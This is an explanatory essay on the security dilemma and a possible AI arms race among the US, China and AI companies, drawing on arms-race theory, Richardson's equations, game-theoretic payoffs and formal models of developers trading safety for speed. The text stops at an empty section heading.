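# The Security Dilemma and an AI Arms Race Among States and Technology Companies

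## What the security dilemma is and who is caught in it

A security dilemma arises when measures that make one actor safer make others less safe, and their responses may leave everyone worse off. Robert Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, described an AI version in a talk in Washington on 2 May 2016. If America's competitors "go to Terminators" while American machines still only help humans, Work said, and the Terminators decide faster, "even if they're bad, how would we respond?" Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, calls this a classic security dilemma, because one state's faster automation makes others less secure and pushes them to automate too.

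A force that lets machines decide in seconds may beat one whose officers take minutes, even if the machines make more mistakes. An army that expects to face such a force may therefore give up human judgement it would rather keep. Scharre compares this to high-frequency trading, where automated trades have contributed to sudden price collapses known as flash crashes. Financial regulators can temporarily halt a market when prices move too fast, but nobody has that power over a war, so any restraint has to come from the states themselves.

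In Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016), a report of the same talk, Work prefers the image of Ironman, a human who is strengthened by the machine but stays in control, to that of the Terminator. He also worries that "we don't think we have much time". About a month earlier, the NZ Herald reported, Work had promised that the United States would not let a machine decide to kill, except against threats faster than human reactions. He thought authoritarian governments might choose differently, because weapons that act alone keep the power to act among a handful of leaders. The question to the Washington audience therefore rested on a guess about what rivals might do later, and such a guess is enough to start the security dilemma.

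### Why states that want peace still arm

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma". Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, starts from groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Theorists call this condition anarchy, meaning only that no government exists to enforce promises between states. Each group has reason to fear attack, so each gathers power, even if none wants conquest. That power makes its neighbours less secure, so they prepare for the worst, and "the vicious circle of security and power accumulation is on".

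In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) gave the definition that later scholars quote: many of the things a state does to become safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but states seldom have such harmless options. Britain, for example, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also raid a rival's coast or cut off its colonies, whatever the British intended. Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when other states cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

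Scharre credits Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) with asking why a state should mind making a rival less secure, since fear may deter the rival. The problem is that if the rival responds by arming too, the first state may have gained nothing or may face a more dangerous kind of warfare. Glaser also argued that arming is sometimes rational even when a rival will respond, so the existence of a security dilemma does not prove that anyone has made a mistake.

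In its pure form, the security dilemma arises between status-quo states, which want to keep what they have, when each mistakes the other for a revisionist state, which wants to change the existing order in its favour. If the rival really is revisionist, restraint can be disastrous. Jervis gives the example of British policy in the 1930s, which treated Hitler as a leader with limited and legitimate grievances and "helped destroy Europe". A government cannot observe its rival's intentions directly, and even a sincere rival cannot bind its successors.

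A state can therefore be content with the present balance and still arm, because it fears falling behind if it doesn't. Jervis found an example in a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. According to the memorandum, if Britain alone built a line, it would gain a defensive advantage; if Russia alone built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage; and if both built, the gains would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off. Building was therefore the safer choice. The memorandum left out the possibility that neither side would build, which Jervis says strongly biased the analysis.

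The same gap appears in some arguments about AI. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, quote Vice President Vance's warning that Americans could find themselves "all enslaved" to Chinese-run AI if the United States pauses for safety. Vance compares pausing alone with pressing on, and leaves out a pause by both countries. He may leave it out because he thinks China would never keep to one, but that belief needs its own evidence.

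### Two games that look alike from outside

Game theory offers a way to measure the value of such a belief. In the games below, two states, A and B, must each choose restraint or racing without knowing the other's choice. Each cell in the tables lists A's payoff first and B's second. The sizes of the payoffs are illustrative.

The first table describes a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt after a story in Rousseau. If the hunters all stay at their posts, they will share a stag, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the rest get nothing. Each hunter would rather have stag but may still chase a rabbit for fear that someone else will.

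| Trust dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back. A's expected payoff is then 4*p* from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, from racing. Restraint is better only if 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, which means *p* must be above two thirds. If both governments estimate the probability at 60 per cent, each expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing. Both therefore race and receive 2, although both would have preferred mutual restraint, which is worth 4 to each. Each can then cite the other's racing as proof that its suspicion was justified.

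Jervis thought that the strongest driver of the security dilemma is fear of the worst outcome, in which a state holds back while the other side races. The arithmetic supports this, since raising the payoff for that outcome from 0 to 1 lowers the confidence a state needs in the other side's restraint from two thirds to one half. Americans disagreed about how bad that outcome would be when they debated a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents believed that the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates said that if the Soviets got the weapon first, catastrophe was "all but certain".

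Now raise the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 5 and leave everything else as it was. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing whatever B does, so A's estimate of *p* no longer matters. Both states race and get 2 each, as the mistrustful pair did in the trust dilemma.

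An observer cannot tell which game two countries are in just from seeing them build up, but the remedies differ. Verification, or checking that the other party is keeping an agreement, might raise *p* from 60 to 80 per cent. In the trust dilemma, restraint would then be worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, which would solve the problem. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the same verification would not remove the incentive to race, because racing would still be worth 4.4. The parties would have to change the payoffs, or expect to meet again often enough that cheating now would lose them later cooperation.

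People close to the subject disagree about which game military AI resembles. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said in a Reuters report carried by Dawn in February 2026 that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", torn between responsible restrictions and the wish not to limit themselves against adversaries. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* cites a commentator named Jin, who uses the same term and adds that governments fear others will free-ride on their restraint. Both remarks would fit a trust dilemma just as well, since governments in either game fear being the only one to hold back. The difference is that in a prisoner's dilemma, a government would keep racing even if it were sure that its rival had stopped.

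*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race to superintelligence (AI far beyond capable people at most mental work) is a trust dilemma. Anyone who believes superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, they reason, must also expect a race for it to raise the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of the system, and of damage to liberal democracy. Those dangers make racing alone worth less than mutual restraint, moving its value from 5 towards 3 in the numbers above. Arbel and Tokson would also lower that value, because leads in AI do not last. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. These are good arguments about what the payoffs should be, but leaders act on the payoffs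 they believe in, and a leader who expects a crisis within those four months may value even a short lead highly.

### The actors, and how AI differs from a missile

The US and Chinese governments are the main pair caught in the security dilemma. Both are large military powers that watch each other, and neither signed the commitment to responsible military AI that 35 of 85 countries accepted at the summit where Brekelmans spoke. Geopolitechs says China refused partly because it is catching up quickly and wants to develop and deploy AI without rules that might keep it in second place.

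Other military powers have their own reasons to arm. Russia and Ukraine are testing AI-guided drones on each other. Countries that build no leading models worry more about depending on others than about being defeated. Chatham House (2026), the London think tank, finds that a growing number of them are looking for trusted alternatives or building up domestic industries because they now see relying on foreign AI as a serious vulnerability.

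The technology companies involved include developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. They also include defence-technology firms such as Anduril and Palantir, which sell drones, sensors or battlefield software to armed forces. Companies compete for customers and do not fear invasion, so the security dilemma does not apply to them directly. Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge, describes the leading American and Chinese developers as being in a nearly zero-sum fight for market share, and warns against assuming that their countries are in the same kind of fight. Companies become involved in the dilemma when a government that feels threatened becomes their customer or regulator.

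Technology companies matter far more in an AI arms race than missile-makers did in the Cold War because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses in every industry. Scharre compares it to electricity or the internal combustion engine rather than to a tank. Most AI funding is private, and most of that money does not go into weapons. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* adds that there is no agreed way to measure who is ahead. One could count deployed military systems, research spending, factories or business adoption, and choose among these measures to support any conclusion.

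A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but its images cannot show whether the software in a data centre plans deliveries or air strikes, so a rival's civilian progress can look like military preparation and cause fear. This ambiguity also makes a growing AI industry weak evidence of an arms race, which is an abnormally fast military build-up by two or more rivals, driven by their competition with each other. A security dilemma can exist well short of an arms race. Scharre denied in 2021 that there was an AI arms race, but thought that a security dilemma already existed.

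### What would have to be true

If a security dilemma is driving a military AI race, several things happen in order, each causing the next.

1. Leaders fear falling behind. They expect a rival's lead in AI to endanger their country, and they hold this view in private planning as well as in speeches that ask for money.
2. They build up because of that fear, faster or further than they would have done without it.
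3. The rival answers. Its own programme grows, changes direction or drops a safeguard in response to what the other side did, and it would not have done so otherwise.
4. Both end worse off than under mutual restraint, through cost, accidents, or wars that neither can control.
5. Governments pass the pressure on to companies, by asking them to work faster or to lift limits on how the military may use their products.

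The evidence may support some of these steps but not others. Fear is easy to document, but it is much harder to show that one programme is a response to another, since two programmes can grow side by side for unrelated reasons. Scharre gives an older case in which most of the steps occurred. Germany developed chemical weapons before and during the First World War partly out of fear of French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides then suffered more, and neither side gained a significant advantage.

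If a badly tested AI weapon kills its own operators, the deaths alone don't show that the security dilemma was to blame. One would also have to show that the weapon was rushed into service out of fear of a rival rather than to meet a budget deadline. For example, while developing the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, the US military ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. Investigators blamed schedule pressure, and the programme's manager spoke of meeting a funding deadline.

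### Other reasons to build

Four other explanations could account for much of the same behaviour as the security dilemma. The first is that a state seeks dominance. The US government's AI Action Plan of 2025 declares a race "to achieve global dominance", and a government that truly wanted this would build AI whether or not it feared its rival. But officials also use such language to rally a bureaucracy, so it does not prove that dominance is the motive. A better test is how a government behaves when it already has a comfortable lead, or when a rival offers limits that the government could verify.

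Profit and lobbying are a second explanation. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the story of a US–China race a critical asset for American AI firms, because it wins them support from their own government and possibly from others. Arbel and Tokson quote a trade-group leader and a tech lobbyist who both invoked the race with China to support a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Jervis allowed for this explanation in 1978, when he noted that pressure from a military-industrial complex makes it especially hard for status-quo powers to cooperate. If lobbying is the main cause, talk of the race should peak when regulation or contracts are at stake, regardless of what China has just done.

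Armies also copy what works in current wars. Russia and Ukraine both use drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission. A general in a third country who sees this may order similar drones without considering any superpower rivalry. Such purchases would depend more on events at the front than on announcements in Beijing or Washington.

Much of the apparent AI arms race may be ordinary modernisation. Armed forces routinely adopt new technology, and Scharre, following the political scientist Michael Wallace, holds that this is not an arms race, even when they have a competitor in mind, unless military spending also grows abnormally fast. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he spoke of an "adoption competition", in which the real contest is over whose military can put the technology to use.

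These accounts can reinforce one another, which makes them hard to separate. Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race may create the rivalry it describes, because each round of investment looks aggressive to the other country, whose response then looks like further evidence of a race. On this view, a slogan that lobbyists adopted to avoid regulation could frighten a foreign defence ministry into its own build-up.

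## Arms-race theory: when fear alone makes rivals arm

Jervis asked why, if the security dilemma is so severe, "are we not all dead?" He answered that its severity depends on how hard it is to attack compared with defending, and on whether other states can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. Fear alone can make two peaceful states arm against each other when attacking is easier and the two kinds of arms look alike. If defending is easier and the arms can be told apart, even frightened states can protect themselves without alarming anyone.

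### The price of defence

Jervis defines the offence as having the advantage when it is easier to destroy another state's army and take its land than to defend one's own. He separates this into two questions, one about money and one about timing. The first is how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If it must spend 50 cents, an arms race dies out. Suppose A buys $100 million of tanks. B restores its safety with $50 million of anti-tank missiles, A responds with another $25 million, and the additions keep halving until the two have spent about $200 million between them. If offsetting a dollar takes $1.50, B must spend $150 million and A then $225 million, and the spending keeps growing with each response.

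The timing question is whether a state is better off striking first, given the forces both sides already have. Before 1914, European leaders had watched Bismarck win short, easy wars and expected the next war to go the same way. They recruited allies in advance, reacted sharply to each other's military budgets and, once war looked likely, hurried to move first. The war then showed that trenches and machine guns gave the defender the advantage.

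When war came, the armies rushed at each other, but the same countries' navies prepared to defend themselves because everyone knew that submarines, mines and coastal fortifications protected a fleet in harbour. The governments had the same aims on land and at sea, so the contrast is good evidence that beliefs about attack and defence affect behaviour in a crisis. Britain and Germany had still raced to build warships, even though neither had an incentive to strike first at sea.

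### Telling defensive arms from offensive ones

Cheap defence reduces the dilemma but does not remove it, because a force that can defend can often attack as well. If other states can see that a weapon is useful only for defence, the dilemma almost disappears. Jervis's clearest examples are forts and fixed guns, which cannot cross a border. Weapons that move easily, depend on surprise or break down fortifications are more useful to an attacker. When states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, peaceful states can recognise one another, an aggressor's purchases give early warning, and governments can agree to ban the weapons that attackers need.

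Diplomats who tried to negotiate a ban on offensive weapons between the world wars spent much of their time defining them. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis thought some distinctions were possible, but he gave examples that supported Madariaga. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without covering the battlefield with anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive. A peaceful state may also want offensive arms to retake lost ground, to keep a promise to an ally, or because defence alone costs too much.

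Jervis combined the two conditions into four cases.

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Others cannot tell defensive arms from offensive ones** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states behave like aggressors, and arms races are likely. | The dilemma exists, but peaceful states can usually find policies that do not threaten each other. |
| **Others can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states get some warning. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms. |

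He thought Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous case. He also thought most periods of history resemble the case to its right, because attacking is usually harder than defending but the same armies can do both.

Nuclear weapons can fall into any of the four categories, depending on how each side bases them. Vulnerable missiles aimed at each other are doubly dangerous, because whoever fires first gains an advantage and the same missile can be used for retaliation or surprise attack. If a state must use more than one missile to destroy one of its enemy's, defence has the advantage and neither side has to react quickly. Missile submarines are safer still. Their missiles are of little use against the other side's submarines, so each government can build as many as it wants without the other needing to respond. If hunting submarines became easy, attack would regain the advantage,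 but a peaceful state could still show its intentions by not buying the equipment to do it.

Leaders act on the situation they believe they are in. Jervis argued that Europe in the 1900s would have been doubly stable if its leaders had understood their own technology. Yet he also wrote that nobody could have separated offensive from defensive forces in Europe for most of the period between 1871 and 1914, and the two claims are hard to reconcile. If a leading theorist had trouble classifying those armies some seventy years later, a general staff is unlikely to do better with a weapon that nobody has yet used in a major war.

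Trager (2024) also challenges the view that easy attack makes the world more dangerous. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* extends a formal model by the political scientist James Fearon and argues that, under certain conditions, a greater offensive advantage can lead to better outcomes.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who worked on the mathematics of weather, began to describe the causes of war in equations while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, writes the result as follows for two countries, A and B:

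dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here *x* is A's level of arms, *y* is B's, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change, say per year. The other terms are these:

- *ky* and *lx* are the reaction terms, which represent fear. The more arms B has, the faster A builds, and *k* sets how strongly A reacts. B reacts to A in the same way with strength *l*.
- −*ax* and −*by* are the fatigue terms. The arms a country already has are a burden, which slows further building.
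- *g* and *h* are the grievance terms. They represent hostility that makes a country build whatever its rival has, and they are negative when a country is content.

If *k* = *l* = 1, *a* = *b* = 2 and *g* = *h* = 10, and both countries begin with no arms, each at first builds 10 units a year. When each has 5 units, fear adds 5, fatigue subtracts 10 and grievance adds 10, so growth has slowed to 5 units a year. At 10 units each, the terms are 10, −20 and 10, which sum to zero, so the build-up stops.

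If *k* and *l* rise to 1.5 and everything else stays the same, the terms at 10 units each are 15, −20 and 10, so both countries keep building. They stop at 20 units each, where 30 − 40 + 10 = 0. Increasing each country's reaction to its rival's arms by half has doubled both arsenals, although neither country has any new grievance.

*Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, gives the general solution. A's arsenal settles at (*bg* + *kh*)/(*ab* − *kl*) and B's at (*lg* + *ah*)/(*ab* − *kl*), provided that *ab* is greater than *kl*. The result is 30/3, or 10, in the first example and 35/1.75, or 20, in the second. As *kl* approaches *ab*, the denominator shrinks and the arsenals grow. When *k* and *l* are both 1.9, each arsenal settles at 100.

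Once *kl* exceeds *ab*, an arms build-up grows without limit. With *k* = *l* = 3, *a* = *b* = 2 as before, and no grievances (*g* = *h* = 0), two completely disarmed countries would stay disarmed. But if each has one unit of arms, fear adds 3 and fatigue subtracts only 2, so both arsenals grow, doubling about every eight months. The build-up also happens if only one country is armed at the start. If A has one unit and B has none, B starts building while A's stock shrinks for about three months. B's new arms then frighten A into building as well, and both arsenals grow without limit.

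Even contented countries may race. With *k* = *l* = 3, *a* = *b* = 2 and *g* = *h* = −10, the two countries' arms balance at 10 units each, but the balance is unstable. Arms dwindle if both countries are below 10, but if a scare or a war elsewhere pushes both above it, they race, although neither has any hostile aim. Richardson thought that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions (*g* or *h*) comes from defensiveness (*k* or *l*).

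Jervis's question about the price of defence involves the same arithmetic. For each extra unit that B holds, the level at which A would stop building rises by *k*/*a*. That is half a unit in the first example, matching the 50 cents that cancelled a dollar, and one and a half units in the runaway race, matching the $1.50.

The lecture notes also describe a variant in which each country reacts to the gap between the two arsenals rather than to the rival's total. This race always settles, and if *a* = *b* = 2 and *g* = *h* = 10, each country ends up with 5 units however strongly they react to a gap, because there is no gap when their arsenals are equal. So two governments that fear only falling behind, and would be satisfied with parity, do not drive each other upwards forever. The danger begins when both want a margin, because they cannot both have one. Before the First World War, for example,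 Britain's policy was to have a fleet as large as the next two navies combined.

### How well the equations fit

Richardson tested the model on the military budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. He added the four budgets and plotted each year's increase against the total. The four points lay almost exactly on a straight line, which implied that growth would have been zero at a total of about £195 million. He interpreted that figure as the amount of defence spending that goodwill between the alliances could have offset.

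| Year | Combined budgets (£ million) | Excess over £195 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 199.2 | 4.2 |
| 1910 | 204.8 | 9.8 |
| 1911 | 214.9 | 19.9 |
| 1912 | 238.7 | 43.7 |
| 1913 | 289.0 | 94.0 |

The excess slightly more than doubled every year, as expected in a runaway race. But four data points are very few, and because Richardson added the alliances together, the total cannot show whether either alliance was reacting to the other. Smith points out that lobbying by a military-industrial complex inside each country could produce the same exponential growth, as could a common response to some third country. The peace researcher Dieter Senghaas went further and called the action-reaction scheme highly dubious, because histories of particular weapons trace them to domestic causes.

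Later researchers estimated the equations for many pairs of countries and found little evidence of stable reactions. Military spending by India and Pakistan from 1962 to 1997 looked more like a Richardson process than most, but the pattern seemed to break down at about the time both countries became nuclear powers. Jervis's theory may explain this, since a state that can retaliate with nuclear weapons has less need to match its rival's every purchase, but one pair of countries is not enough to confirm that explanation.

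Richardson said that his equations describe only "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They prove that fear is enough to cause a runaway arms race under certain conditions, but they do not show how often those conditions have existed.

### Fear or greed

Governments think a lot about what their rivals want. In the spiral model, both states want only security, and each mistakes the other's precautions for hostile plans. In the deterrence model, one state is an aggressor that only strength will stop. Charles Glaser calls such a state "greedy", meaning that it wants to expand for reasons other than its own security.

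The two models imply opposite policies. According to *Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024), the standard advice is to deter a greedy state. If China and Russia are greedy, the United States should strengthen its military advantages, communicate its resolve and try to weaken them economically and politically. If they are insecure, the same measures may increase the fear that makes them arm.

A build-up is ambiguous evidence because it fits both models. In January 1939, Mussolini told British prime minister Neville Chamberlain that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked what further arms could be for. He was right to suspect Hitler, but Jervis warns that inferring hostile intent from a rival's arms is especially likely to be wrong, because states underestimate how much they threaten others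 and so see no innocent reason for a rival to arm.

Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, shows that these growing suspicions, which some writers blame on psychological bias, can be rational. In his model, each state is either greedy or interested only in security, and neither knows which kind the other is. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose state A thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that state B is greedy. A expects a greedy B to arm nine times out of ten, and a B that wants only security to arm five times out of ten, out of fear. If B arms, A should raise its estimate that B is greedy to about 44 per cent. If B holds back, A should lower its estimate to about 8 per cent, which is a larger change.

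Kydd finds that weak states, and states for which a race or a war would be very costly, are especially likely to hold back as a signal of good intentions. The United States and China are not weak, but a war between them could be ruinous, so such signals are still possible in his model. The signal has to carry some military risk, or an aggressor could send it too. Words alone did not help Kaiser Wilhelm II, who worsened relations with Britain when he told a journalist that Germany was building its navy against Japan.

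### When arming is the right choice

If, as Glaser holds, arming can be rational even when a rival will respond, governments need a way to tell a wise build-up from a foolish one. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser (2004) proposes judging a build-up by whether it is the best way for a state to protect itself in its circumstances. If it is, he argues, arming is the right policy even if it provokes a war. An arms race makes war unnecessarily likely when a state enters it even though its situation did not require it to arm.

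In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser also identifies a gap in the usual account of the security dilemma. If A builds up and B responds, A becomes less secure than it was just after building, but not necessarily less secure than before it began. Equal build-ups can even make both sides safer, as when two nuclear powers each put missiles on submarines that the other cannot find. Both end up worse off only if something else happens, such as wasting money they needed for other things, adopting weapons that favour attack, or convincing each other that they are greedy. A critic of American or Chinese military AI therefore has to show more than that one country's programme provoked the other's.

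Randall Schweller made a more basic objection in a 1996 article, *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias*. He argued that theorists of the security dilemma assume away states that want more than security, and that where such a greedy state exists, there is no security dilemma. If Schweller is right, its neighbours arm because they are in danger, not because they have misunderstood anything.

Glaser disagrees, because a state can be both greedy and insecure. Threatening a greedy state may then give it a second reason to arm. Another reply comes from Kydd's model, which includes greedy states from the start. In the model, two states that want only security can still frighten each other because greedy ones might exist.

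Jervis also did not assume that the security dilemma explains every rivalry. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recalls reading an article in which Jervis argued that it did not cause the Cold War. Surprised, Gavin asked him, "If the Cold War is not a security dilemma, then what is?" The article rebuts Schweller's charge against Jervis, but it also supports Schweller's case, because pure security dilemmas must be rare if the most famous arms race of the twentieth century was not one. The replies show that a rival's greed does not make its fear irrelevant. Applying the dilemma to the United States and China still requires evidence of what each government wants.

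### Where AI falls among the four cases

Outsiders will often be unable to tell defensive AI from offensive AI. A program that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair a network or break into someone else's. An image-recognition system that picks out tanks in a drone's video can help an army guard a border or attack across it. Jervis's tests relied mostly on physical limits, such as whether a gun can move, but an operator can copy software to a new place or give it a new target without building anything.

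Some military uses of AI are easier to classify as offensive or defensive. Systems that automatically shoot down incoming rockets and missiles give ships, bases and vehicles what Scharre calls "immediate localized defense" in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. They protect only what is close to them, so they are more like a fort than a tank. But an army could still use them to cover an advance, as Egypt did with its air defences in 1973.

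Governments also have trouble finding out what AI their rivals have. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Jervis thought that a peaceful state could wait before arming because an attacker's purchases are hard to hide and take time. But an improvement in software may be easy to hide and quick to spread.

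Richardson's equations give an idea of the harm such ignorance could do. A government can react only to its estimate of the rival's arms. If each government overestimates the other's arms by half, the effect is the same as raising *k* and *l* from 1 to 1.5, and the arsenals in the example above settle at 20 each instead of 10. Underestimates would shrink the arsenals but create other dangers. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computer networks.

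Experts disagree about whether AI will favour attack. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that it could help to invent biological weapons, find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence impenetrable. The threats to submarines and launchers matter especially to the United States and China. Each can tolerate much progress by the other as long as it is sure it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. If AI removed that certainty, falling behind would be far more dangerous. Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and others think espionage would soon erase any lead. Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

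The balance may also depend on how much both sides invest, which Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examine in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* For example, an attacker and a defender might search a program with 100 hidden flaws, using equally good AI tools and not knowing what the other has found. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that it alone finds. If each side finds 10 per cent of the flaws, the attacker will have about 9 to use (100 × 0.1 × 0.9). If each finds half, the attacker will have about 25. If each finds 90 per cent, the number falls back to about 9, and if both find everything, it falls to zero.

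In this example, better tools help the attacker at first and the defender later. Two experts who agree about the technology could still disagree about whether it favors attackers or defenders, because they are thinking of different years. The later advantage also depends on defenders installing repairs promptly, and a single remaining flaw may be enough for a serious attack.

Much of military AI thus belongs in the top row of Jervis's table, where others cannot tell defensive arms from offensive ones. It is uncertain whether it belongs on the left, where attack has the advantage, or on the less dangerous right, where defence does, and the answer may differ between cyber operations and drones. Governments have a poor record of judging this. European leaders expected attack to be easy before the First World War, and British and French leaders expected defence to be easy before the Second.

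### Wars too fast for people to control

Besides budgets, researchers have used Richardson's *x* and *y* to represent numbers of warships, the accuracy of missiles and feelings of hostility. The variables could also represent the share of military decisions that each side leaves to machines, which was the kind of competition Robert Work feared.

Scharre argued in 2021 that people and machines together would make the best decisions, but machines alone would make the fastest. If both sides automate to keep up, neither gains an advantage in speed, and both have given up some control. Scharre compared this to evolution, in which predators and their prey may both become faster without either gaining on the other. Such a race could happen without an unusual rise in military spending.

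Some Chinese scholars have speculated about a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for human decisions, and American writers have called a similar idea "hyperwar". At that speed, a skirmish could spread before any leader had decided to widen it, and leaders who wanted to end a war might find their own forces acting faster than they could give orders.

Commanders have good reason to resist this, because they want control over their own forces. But their resistance may be weaker than the fatigue in Richardson's model. A country pays for its warships every year through taxes, but it may not suffer from losing control until a crisis, when it is too late to slow down.

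### Weapons fielded before they are ready

Competition can also leave engineers less time to test a weapon. If A believes that B will field a similar system next year, six more months of testing will look like six months of vulnerability. A may then deploy early, and B may cut its own tests in response. Neither gains a lasting lead, and both have less reliable weapons, which may endanger other countries' soldiers as well as their own. If a poorly tested drone kills foreign troops near a disputed border, the troops' government may be unable to tell whether the drone malfunctioned or was ordered to attack.

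Deadline pressure can override caution even without a rival, as it did when the V-22 Osprey programme skipped most of its planned tests of one hazard. Four crashes during development killed 30 service members, and the Defense Department continued the programme. Scharre does not think officials knowingly accepted 30 deaths to get the aircraft. Nobody knows a new technology's accident rate before testing it, so an official who cuts the tests also loses information that might have shown the cut to be a mistake.

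Between 2006 and 2020, accidents outside war killed more than 5,000 American service members, and accidents of all kinds caused nearly a third of deaths in the US forces. Machine learning adds ways for weapons to fail that armed forces are not used to. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, reported in a 2019 study for Congress that the Pentagon's testing was "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". The Pentagon ordered a new testing framework in 2021.

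Even a slow bureaucracy can rush in this way. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from conception to deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight. Militaries want weapons that work, so they have a reason to test thoroughly, but fear of a rival can weaken that reason. Scharre therefore advises governments not to proclaim an "AI arms race", because a rival that believes them may cut back its own testing to keep up.

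## Formal models of an AI race: when racing pays and when restraint does

A developer that cuts testing to keep up with a rival gains speed but loses safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this trade-off mathematically, and later models build on it. The models' conclusions differ because they use different assumptions about how much winning is worth and who a disaster would harm. Most of the models concern superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches capable people at most mental work. They apply to drones or targeting software only if a small lead in those could also decide a conflict.

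### Trading safety for speed

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0 (the team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

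Suppose two teams are complete enemies, capability ranges from 0 to 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Both settle on a safety level of 50 per cent. If one team cut its safety by a percentage point, its chance of finishing first would rise by a point. Its AI is safe half the time, so this would add half a point to its expected payoff. But its AI would also be a point more likely to cause a disaster if it won, and because it wins half the time, this would subtract half a point. Neither team therefore has a reason to change its safety level, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

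With five teams, each wins only one time in five and suffers from its own carelessness only that often, so the teams cut their safety to 20 per cent. Less enmity leads them to choose more safety, because losing is less bad for them.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| **Complete enmity (*e* = 1)** | 50% | 80% |
| **Half as much enmity (*e* = 0.5)** | 0% | 60% |

Risk-taking also depends on the technology. If capability ranged from 0 to 2, skill would matter more relative to corner-cutting, and two complete enemies would take no risks.

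Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result is that a race can become more dangerous when the teams know more about their capabilities. If the two complete enemies learn their own capabilities, whether or not they also learn each other's, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent. A team that learns it is weak cuts corners on safety to compensate, and a leader that learns its rival is close behind also cuts corners.

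This result depends on the teams choosing only once. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance towards a safety threshold that keeps rising. They race for ever if the risk of disaster is low and do not race if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the firms in that model observe each other's progress and respond to it. If one firm speeds up, the other can speed up too, which gives the first a reason not to. Governments also decide repeatedly, so the newer result probably fits them better, provided they can see what the other side is doing soon enough to react.

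### The laggard's gamble

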